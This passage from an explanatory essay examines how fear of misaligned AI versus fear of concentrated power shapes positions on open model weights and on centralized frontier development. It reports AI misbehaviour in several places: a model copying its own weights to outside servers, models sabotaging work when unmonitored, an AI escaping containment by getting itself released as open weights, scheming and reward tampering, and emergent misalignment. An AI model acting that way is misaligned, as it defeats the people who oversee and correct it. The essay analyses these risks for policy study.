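# How rival AI risk priorities lead to opposite positions on open weights and centralized AI development

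## What are the two priorities, and which policies do they dispute?

People who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI disagree about which danger to fear most. Some worry most about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer stop. Others worry most about concentrated human power, where AI systems obey only a handful of people, who then answer to no one.

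Which risk people rank first affects the laws they support. At a legislative hearing on the most powerful AI models, a witness who fears misaligned AI most may ask for a ban on publishing such models and see little harm in a market with two or three developers. A witness who fears concentrated power most may ask legislators to protect publication and keep as many developers as possible in business. Both want to prevent a catastrophe, but each may think the other's proposal would make one more likely.

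In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez observed that people who all want innovation, democratic accountability and less catastrophic risk were reaching "very different conclusions". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralizing access can then seem reasonable. Konwinski still objects to centralization because a few private companies would decide who may work at the frontier.

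### The risks and their names

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers shape a model's behavior through training rather than writing it out line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis prepared for governments, describes two ways in which training can go wrong. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for the goal they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

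AI takeover is the extreme outcome, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. For example, a model might copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach and defeat every attempt to shut the copies down. Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "loss of control," which they say requires AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Parts of this ability have appeared in laboratories. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Beyond that, experts disagree widely. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

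Power concentration means that a person, company or state uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power far beyond today's level. In Hadshar's fictional example, the systems of a company called Apex AI learn to do AI research in 2029. The United States government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into one classified project. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, those systems draft most of the council's proposals, filter what its other members learn, and steer each major decision towards what Apex's executives want.

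The danger in that story comes from AI systems doing what Apex's executives want. Power concentration requires systems that reliably serve a few people, unlike AI takeover, which requires systems that escape everyone's control. Hadshar notes that doubts about alignment could deter people from a power grab, since the AI might turn on them. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize a state illegitimately, is the most abrupt form of power concentration. Hadshar also describes slower routes, through overwhelming wealth and control over what other people know.

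Misuse is a separate risk, in which people use AI to cause harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons attacks. For example, a criminal might retrain a downloaded model until it helps him break into company networks. The model does what he asks, so the harm does not come from misalignment. He also gains no lasting control over society.

Misuse is a separate concern from the other two, but it is easily confused with them, which would spoil any test of whether a person's main fear predicts a policy. Much of the public case for restricting models rests on misuse. Asawa and Gonzalez report that the camp that wants tight access fears what "bad actors" could do with frontier models, and they give software vulnerabilities and biological weapons as examples. A person who asks for restrictions on those grounds has not yet expressed a view about misaligned AI.

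The two dangers also call for different work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists them under separate headings. It recommends addressing the misuse of open models with tests for worst-case misuse before release, filtering of training data, and tools that trace harmful models back to their origin. For loss of control, it recommends clear red lines, checks on the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and written reasoning that humans can still read and monitor. A writer who separates the two dangers can reach different conclusions about each. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, rates the takeover threat from open models as limited, because the best closed models stay about six months ahead, and calls human misuse the more troubling risk.

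The distinction between misuse and power concentration is less clear. In everyday speech, a general who stages a coup with AI has misused it. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* argues that misuse differs radically depending on who commits it. For policy, the useful distinction is between an act of harm and a lasting gain of control, because access affects them in opposite ways. Wide access puts dangerous tools into more hands, while narrow access gives the few who keep it an advantage over everyone else.

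### What published weights allow

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They set how strongly the parts of its network influence one another, and so largely determine its output for a given input. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the weights gets the trained model without paying that cost.

Under restricted access, people can use a model only through a service that its developer controls, or only after the developer has approved them. A developer that wants to keep control leaves the weights on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. The developer can then watch for abuse, refuse requests, close accounts and fix a flaw for all users at once. Some developers let customers fine-tune a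 model through the API, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, but the developer still sets the terms.

Open weights remove that control. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then do the following:

- run the model privately, without sending sensitive data to another company;
- examine the model directly, and test it for flaws;
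- fine-tune it for any purpose, such as a minority language or medical notes;
- remove its safeguards, for example by training it on harmful requests and answers;
- pass copies on, and ignore any correction that the developer issues later.

Developers have found no dependable way to allow the useful items on this list while preventing the harmful ones. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful retraining, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can still disable the safeguards. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own needs. Developers also cannot take back a release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

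Published weights let people use and adapt a finished model, but they do not supply the data, computing power or staff needed to train its successor. Downloading a strong model therefore does not turn a university or a start-up into a frontier developer, meaning an organization that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

People often call such models "open source", usually incorrectly. For a model to be open source, its developer must publish the training code and sufficient information about the data along with the weights. Meta released its Llama models with weights and the code for running them, but without the training code and under a restrictive license, so Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source. The BigScience collaboration released its model BLOOM with weights, data and code, though the license limits how people may use it. Specialists have not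 settled exactly which components and license terms a model needs to qualify as open source.

The difference affects how well people can check a model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that access to training data may help explain a model's outputs, and that replicating a model typically requires nearly all of its components and a record of how the developer built it. Someone with only the weights can observe what the model does but may not be able to tell why, which makes it harder to find a secret loyalty, a covert tendency to advance one actor's interests.

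### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "open" and "closed" AI usually mix three questions:

1. Does the developer publish the weights?
2. How many independent frontier developers exist? Centralization means that this number falls, at the limit to one project.
3. How much can outsiders see of a developer's work, such as its training data, its safety measures, its internal use of AI and the way it takes decisions?

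The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. If five frontier companies all kept their weights private and sold access through an API, development would be decentralized, but nobody outside the companies could download a frontier model. Those companies could admit independent auditors or refuse them all. If one international public project trained the only frontier model and published its weights, code, data and minutes, development would be completely centralized and completely open. Hadshar's hypothetical American project is just as centralized, but it is classified, and only people with the right connections get its best tools.

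Asawa and Gonzalez want more open science but say that it need not mean releasing weights. They suggest secure arrangements in which trusted researchers examine a model's internals under rules that the developer cannot change at will. Some companies do the reverse, publishing a model's weights while saying little about its training data.

The questions affect one another in practice. Open weights let smaller firms build products without a large firm's permission, which may reduce the large firm's power. But Asawa and Gonzalez argue that weaker open models would leave the underlying consolidation in place, since only a few organizations could afford to train frontier models.

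The table gives the answer that each priority is usually said to favor.

| Policy question | Misaligned AI as the main fear | Concentrated power as the main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer publish the weights of its strongest models? | No: restricted access | Yes, or else wide access by other means |
| How many frontier developers should exist? | Few, perhaps one, so that rivalry does not erode safety | Several, independent of one another |
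| How much should outsiders see? | Enough to verify safety, while weights and dangerous research stay secret | Much more, including what a model is trained to do and whom it serves |

The people involved provide some support for these expectations. The forum post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* lists efforts to keep research and model weights unreleased as one of the prominent ways the AI safety community gains influence. Hadshar, who wants to prevent power concentration, concedes that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. Hadshar's proposed remedies match much of the right-hand column: wide sharing of the best capabilities where that is safe, data centers in several democracies, mandatory transparency, and protection for whistleblowers.

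These tendencies still need to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt them. Astral Codex Ten found that most AI safety organizations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights. A CSET explainer published after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI called the two-camp picture an oversimplification and distinguished five priorities: innovation, national security, oversight, safety, and a balanced distribution of power in the industry. It also observed that people with the same priority can disagree. For example, some who put safety first favor open models because more people can then find and fix the flaws. Still, CSET expected people facing uncertain evidence to emphasize the benefits or risks in the area they care about most, and the table is based on the same idea.

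### Who takes part

Five kinds of participants appear in these disputes.

- Safety nonprofits, such as SaferAI and 80,000 Hours, try to reduce severe risks from AI through research, advice and advocacy.
- Research institutes, such as CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI, study policy options and publish analysis for officials.
- Open-model groups, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, build models in the open and share them for others to study and adapt.
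- Companies develop most of the strongest models and differ in how they release them: Anthropic sells access to closed models, DeepSeek publishes weights, and OpenAI has done both.
- Governments write the rules, run testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and are themselves customers for AI.

Companies have financial interests on both sides. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that a frontier company's safety argument, even a sincere one, can also limit competition. CFG notes that a company may publish weights to raise demand for its other products. People who fear concentrated power may see the state both as a check on companies and as the next actor to escape all checks. Hadshar gives the example of stronger government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

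## Why does fear of misaligned AI count against releasing model weights?

Developers cannot take back a model once they have published its weights. This matters a great deal to people whose greatest fear is misaligned AI, because no test can yet show before release that a model has the goals its developer intended.

Their argument against publishing the weights of very capable models has four premises:

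1. Nobody can recall published weights if the model later proves misaligned.
2. Some people who run the model will skip precautions against loss of control.
3. Anyone can retrain the model, which may change its goals as well as its safeguards.
4. A pause or shutdown cannot reach copies that nobody tracks.

### How the argument works

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds nothing wrong and publishes the weights. In September, researchers discover that the model sabotages its work when it detects that nobody will check. If the developer had restricted access to the model, it would switch the model off and investigate. Because the weights are public, the faulty model would keep running on company servers and home computers, and users would choose whether to download a corrected version.

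Testers can also miss dangers that arise only after release. Meta published a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. In February 2025, other researchers released about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and cheap fine-tuning on such examples can make an older model better at hard problems. Meta could not have measured that effect before release. Later advances of this kind apply to every capable model already in circulation, so a model too weak to escape human control at release may later become able to.

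The premise about precautions mostly concerns people who mean no harm. Most technical research on keeping AI under control assumes that whoever runs the system wants to control it. The precautions include limiting what a model may do without permission and using a second model to check its work. A frontier developer in a race might implement these precautions badly, but it has the money and staff to implement them and a strong interest in controlling its own system. A model with published weights may have thousands of operators. Some will not know about the precautions, and others will find them too slow or expensive. A few may give up control on purpose. In April 2023, an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent was primitive and did no serious damage, but someone would probably try the same with a far stronger model.

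Retraining can undo a model's good behavior, because that behavior also came from training. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed. They also describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI trained a version to perform malicious tasks, judged it no more dangerous than other available models, and went ahead with the release. Users have since posted hundreds of versions without the safeguards.

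*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* extends the point to loss of control. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles, partly to guard against that risk. Such training would offer little protection in an open model, because users could undo it with further training.

They could also damage it by accident. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without disclosing this to the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated requests, for example by giving malicious advice. The experimenters chose the insecure code deliberately, but an operator might train on harmful examples without noticing.

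A pause would be harder to enforce on a model whose weights have been published. To stop the use of a dangerous closed model, governments would have to deal with one company and its data centers. With a published model, they would have to find copies on private machines in every country, and a firm facing a national ban could run the model through a foreign subsidiary. Laws against film and music piracy have failed for decades to stop people from sharing files. An effective ban on possessing weights might need severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, which would alarm anyone who fears concentrated power.

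Restricting access to weights does not guarantee that they stay private. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan.

Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, adds a danger that arises only if the AI is misaligned. People who worried about AI before language models often discussed the "boxing problem" of whether an AI on an isolated computer could talk its creator into letting it out. A misaligned model that managed to get its own weights published would no longer need to persuade anyone, because other people would download it and run it for their own reasons.

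### Which premises concern misuse?

If every user of a published model meant well, nobody would use it for an attack, and the misuse argument against release would fail. The misalignment argument would still hold, because careless users could run a model whose goals have gone wrong. The premise about skipped precautions therefore belongs mainly to the misalignment argument, as does Goedecke's escape route.

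The premises that released weights can't be recalled and that their copies can't be tracked support the case based on misuse as well as the one based on misalignment. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) bases the irreversibility argument on misuse. He expects that people in 2035 will easily break the safeguards of today's best models, and that some of those models' capabilities, especially in biology, will still be as deadly as they are now. He adds that the danger exists even if a company doesn't publish its best model, because an open equivalent will follow within years.

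Retraining also supports both cases, but most public argument about it concerns people who remove safeguards to do harm. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy staff, introduces open weights entirely as a biosecurity issue. The harm investigators have already documented is also misuse. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery online. The foundation found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because the models run offline, where no company can detect the offenders' activity.

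There is no comparable record of an open model escaping human control, and the misalignment argument is mostly a forecast about stronger models. In the forum discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad because it hastens the time to AGI. Is this true?*, one participant complains that outsiders often think AI safety advocates greatly fear the direct effects of publishing current models. The participant rarely sees that fear among people who understand the field.

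Misuse and AI takeover also require different amounts of computing power. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon, and some help when an experiment fails, needs very little, so published weights give them almost everything the model can contribute. An AI system trying to take control from governments and companies would probably need to run at a very large scale, which takes data centers as well as weights. For the near future, this makes open weights a more serious problem for misuse than for AI takeover.

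### Bostrom's early version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case against some kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before people argued about downloading language models. He uses "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He asks how it would affect the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good.

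Bostrom's main worry is that openness would make the race to build superintelligent AI closer. If all developers share the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Bostrom imagines that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a long lead could stop and do the work, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead to someone less careful. The same applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

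Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI. He quotes Elon Musk's claim, made when OpenAI was founded, that the best defense was to give AI to as many people as possible, but doubts that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same code may all have the same flaw, and even a stable balance between AI systems might not favor humans.

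Bostrom also thinks openness can improve safety by letting outside experts correct developers' bias. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because capability is easier to measure. Outside experts may also care more about safety than a company's own staff do. Bostrom therefore supports openness about safety methods, and generally about goals and governance. He thinks publishing code and science may do little harm while advanced AI is far off, provided that a project can stop sharing them later. But a project that keeps that option cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI.

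Bostrom's argument applies only partly to weights. A rival that downloads a model gets a working system but not everything needed to build one, so releasing weights narrows the gap between competitors less than complete openness about code and methods would. Bostrom also says little about what happens to a flawed model after thousands of people have copied it. The irreversibility argument addresses that problem, and it would hold even without a race.

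Safety researchers disagreed about openness from the start. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, which discusses Bostrom's paper, noted disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community. She said the fear of concentrating power over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the choice of its values was justified.

### The claim that nobody has a plan

Writers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, have argued since early 2025 that nobody has a plan for preventing loss of control in open models. They are responding to a common view among researchers that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading companies. In this view, those companies have the strongest models, so they should encounter dangerous behavior first and can warn everyone else before open models catch up. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time to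 prepare defenses.

The warning would have to pass through several stages, and the critics doubt each of them:

- The company has to report what it finds, though doing so could damage its business.
- Experts have to agree that the finding is serious. When researchers first showed models scheming or tampering with their own rewards in experiments, other experts disputed what the results meant.
- Every developer of open models has to hold back. One that goes ahead would expose the world to much the same risk as if they all did.
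- Governments have to act within months, and in many countries at once.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) observes that most of the capable open models now come from China. He wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own rather than leave the field to Chinese developers. A person who fears misaligned AI could accept this advice without thinking open weights are safe, because if strong open models will appear anyway, it is better that people build on a carefully trained one.

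Some other forum users reply that not every operator needs to be careful. If the most powerful developers keep their own systems under control, they can use them to defend against misaligned systems elsewhere and to stay ahead of those systems in research and resources. This depends on closed models staying both stronger and trustworthy, and critics of the companies doubt that the models will be trustworthy.

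Another reply is that developers could stop publishing weights shortly before models become dangerous, once they can do AI research on their own, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The Llama example counts against relying on tests for these abilities at release, since better methods may bring them out later. One user therefore prefers a limit based on the computing power used in training. That limit would be harder to evade by later fine-tuning, but it would also restrict many models that never become dangerous.

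People who replied to the warning about loss of control proposed very different policies, though most of them took it seriously. Some rejected all restrictions on open models. They proposed putting far more resources into defense, and using transparency and open science to keep the large companies from being reckless. Others thought that only a halt to all frontier development would be enough.

### What alignment researchers gain from open weights

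Open weights also help people study misalignment, though Betley and colleagues did not strictly need them to discover emergent misalignment, because they could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They also found the effect in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The follow-up work did need open weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in open models from three families, including one with only half a billion parameters, which researchers can study without a large computing budget. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group found a pattern of internal activity linked to the bad behavior in one altered model. By suppressing that pattern in other models, which they had trained on different harmful data, they reduced the bad behavior there. A customer using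 an ordinary API cannot do this, because the service does not let anyone see or change the model's internal activity.

This is good evidence against banning all open models, but it does not show that developers must publish their most capable ones, since small models were enough for these experiments. Some forms of misalignment may appear only in stronger systems, and outsiders would then need access to those. But they could study those systems in a secure facility, as Asawa and Gonzalez propose, while the developer keeps control of the weights. Unlike publication, this requires someone to decide who gets access, and a company could turn away its critics.

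### Is the danger at the frontier instead?

Some people who fear AI takeover think that open weights distract from its most likely source. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same, until nobody can contain the result. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. The company stands to lose from a ban on them, which is a reason to check his premises carefully.

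danielms argues that current open models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work long enough on their own, to begin improving themselves. He adds that developers behind the frontier could not use them for that purpose either, because AI research and training need huge amounts of computing power. He says the systems that frontier companies use internally are far ahead, and he thinks the gap is probably widening. He concludes that governments should stop frontier development, and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development. He thinks a ban on open weights is unnecessary for stopping frontier development and might be counterproductive.

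There is some evidence that frontier research is speeding up. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal blog post by an OpenAI employee, discusses a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Skeptics replied that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The study also covers only one company. If developers of open models speed up too, the gap may not widen, and Hedlin says it is narrowing.

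Even if danielms is right about the present, his conclusion depends on the word "immediate". If Congress stopped frontier development tomorrow, open models at today's level would remain in use, and cheaper computing and better fine-tuning could make them more capable. The authorities could inspect a few large data centers but could not track copies of the open models. A lasting halt would therefore eventually need some policy on open weights, though perhaps only for models much more capable than today's.

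Takeover scenarios mostly place the danger where danielms does. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes AI 2027, a widely read scenario, for mentioning open source only once, in passing. The post also notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected open models to fall behind because almost all progress in algorithms now happens inside the leading companies. If he is right, a misaligned system is more likely to emerge in a company's own data center than from a downloaded model.

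In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) goes further and treats open weights as a way to slow frontier AI development. Writing to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just called for a slower pace, he proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Such a law might slow development by reducing investment in research. By Bostrom's economic reasoning, a company has less reason to pay for discoveries if it cannot profit from them exclusively. But Bostrom considered the overall effect of openness uncertain, since it also spreads ideas and avoids duplicated work.

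Gold's law would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use, so a company could stop selling its strongest system and use it for AI research instead. The law would not restrict the self-improvement that danielms fears, and only the company's staff would have access to the system.

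## Why does fear of misaligned AI favor fewer frontier developers?

A developer's own systems can be unsafe even if their weights are private, so people who fear misaligned AI also care how many organizations work at the frontier. They prefer fewer, arguing that competition shortens the time developers spend on safety, that each additional developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake, and that governments can inspect, protect or shut down a few sites more easily than many.

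### How competition cuts safety work

As Bostrom argued, a developer that stops for safety work may lose its lead to a less careful rival. This can push developers to cut that work short even if all of them would prefer to finish it, because none can be sure that the others will wait. The problem is worse with ten companies, because each has to trust nine others.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they call this a collective action problem and doubt that one country could solve it by stopping. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese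 company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

Competition can also affect what developers build. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more useful to customers, so a developer that limits these for safety may lose business. A developer without rivals could choose the safer design without losing customers to a competitor. But a single American project might still race against a Chinese one, and Hadshar and the researcher Tom Davidson doubt that merging projects would clearly reduce racing or improve security.

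### The arithmetic of repeated risks

More developers could add risk even if none of them hurried. Suppose that each of n developers independently has probability p of building a catastrophically misaligned system. The chance that at least one does so is 1-(1-p)^n. If p is 5%, that chance is about 14% for three developers and 40% for ten. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows p.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, either every developer would fail or none would, and the risk would stay at 5% however many there were. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose a flaw in the methods everyone uses has a 4% chance of ruining every system, and each developer adds a separate risk of about 1% through its own mistakes. With one developer, the total risk is still 5%.

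| Number of developers | Independent failures | Mostly shared risk | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 5% |

Frontier developers train similar kinds of models in similar ways, and they hire from one another. Scher and colleagues attribute misalignment mainly to deep learning, the method behind all of these models. If they are right, much of the risk is shared. But developers differ in how long they test, how well they guard their systems and how they respond to warnings, and those differences make some failures independent. The risk that current methods can't produce aligned systems is probably closer to shared than independent. Even in the mostly shared case, though, going from one developer to ten nearly triples the risk.

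The size of p matters too. If p were 90%, a single developer would be very likely to cause a disaster, and adding nine more would change little. Someone who believes this has much more reason to want no developers at all than to want only one. If p were 0.1%, even ten developers would create a risk of only about 1%.

The risk in the formula depends on the number of attempts, and one developer can make many. A single project that trained ten systems in a row without learning anything about alignment could run as much risk as ten projects that trained one each. Centralization helps only if it leads to fewer attempts or makes each one safer. Supporters hope a central project would examine each system thoroughly, use any aligned system to improve alignment research, and wait before training the next.

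### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem that affects even people with good intentions. When several actors can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. As a result, someone takes the step more often than would be best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much.

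If ten careful developers are each deciding whether to train a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1-0.9^10, or about 65%, assuming their judgments are independent. This unilateralist's curse affects the decision to go ahead, while the earlier calculation covered what happens to developers who have already done so, so an industry could suffer from both.

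Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should defer somewhat to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle has a poor historical record, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Many useful discoveries came from people who ignored prevailing opinion. That record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because society survived its past mistakes and could correct them.

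*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent. For example, a developer who knows that nine others have considered the same step and held back could take their restraint as a warning. But companies rarely know why a rival has held back. They also have a financial reason to go ahead, unlike the well-meaning actors in the original argument, so the problem may be worse in a commercial market.

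### Inspecting, protecting and stopping a few sites

The field of frontier developers is small enough that inspectors could realistically watch all of it, and fewer sites would make their work easier. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Hausenloy and colleagues note that cloud companies already track how much computing power their customers use. They cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. Expertise is also scarce. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty related to MIRI's, cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

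Fewer sites might also be easier to protect from theft, and a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that companies may be unable to stop determined governments from stealing weights unless their own government helps. Suppose that spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. If they had to divide their effort among three projects, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of stealing at least one model would rise to about 70%. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the single project is at least as well guarded as each of the three and that any of the three models would be equally dangerous in the wrong hands.

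Development is also easier to stop when there are fewer developers. If the only project gets a frightening test result, its managers or the governments above them can order a halt. With ten companies, the other nine would still have to learn of the result and be convinced to stop.

### What three proposals would centralize

Three groups have turned these arguments into detailed plans. Each plan sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. For scale, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

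| Plan | Who may train the most capable models | Computing power | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One international institution | Ban on all other training above a limit, with 10^24 FLOP suggested | The institution vets its findings before sharing them, even with member states |
| ControlAI's licensing plan | Licensed developers, but nobody may build superintelligence | License to train above 10^25 FLOP, and to run data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second | AI systems may not improve other AI systems; no rule on publication |
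| MIRI's draft agreement | Nobody | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Ban on research that advances general AI or undermines verification |

MAGIC would centralize development itself. It would start by trying to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, and stop if it could not. Its scientists would work in separate groups, face prison for revealing secrets and be barred from joining similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues defend the secrecy with the example that MAGIC might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model. Anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models far more powerful.

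They admit that this could slow safety research, because a variety of groups would probably make faster progress than one. They would therefore consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security harder. They do not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

The nonprofit ControlAI would centralize permission to develop advanced AI. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws, and scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

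ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the American government, describes a system under which several companies could get licenses. An applicant would have to explain how it would shut down a dangerous model, and a safety board could order the shutdown. The limit for data centers equals the peak output of about a hundred Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. *A Narrow Path* includes an international research project called GUARD, and one reader saw the whole plan as a version of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors.

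Another reader objected that watching large data centers would not easily stop people from finding better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Eventually, home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that monitored training runs use only approved methods.

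The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Secretly reaching 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s at half their peak speed would take about four years.

### One permitted project or none

MAGIC would let one institution continue frontier development, while MIRI's draft would stop everyone. Supporters of a halt often consider the exception for one project a mistake. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium without mentioning MAGIC. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* welcomed the omission, arguing that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference whether a company, an army or an international body builds it. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly compares a halt with an American national project and finds only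 the halt acceptable.

The difference between MAGIC and a halt matters just as much to people who fear concentrated power. Whoever controlled MAGIC could gain exclusive access to the world's most capable AI. *Taking control* (2023), which also supports MAGIC, says the project would give the world democratic oversight, but that depends on member states being able to control it. Under a halt, nobody would have a new superintelligent system to monopolize. Scher and colleagues make this point in response to the charge that their agreement would encourage authoritarianism. They say that if development continues, one to ten people may control the most powerful technology.

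Enforcing a halt would still give some governments a lot of power. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and approve surprise inspections. Countries outside the agreement could not own large numbers of AI chips, and members could impose sanctions or take stronger action against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Governments would track chips and monitor researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that they could abuse these powers. A halt could also protect companies that are already ahead, because they could keep using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP while newcomers could not legally train their own.

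The council would need consensus to make changes. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the more cautious government could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it. But either government could block a stricter limit.

A halt might eventually lead back to a single project. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI. The halt's negotiators would then have to decide who runs that project, though some later designs, such as *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, would let several states switch it off.

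### Can rivals make one another safer?

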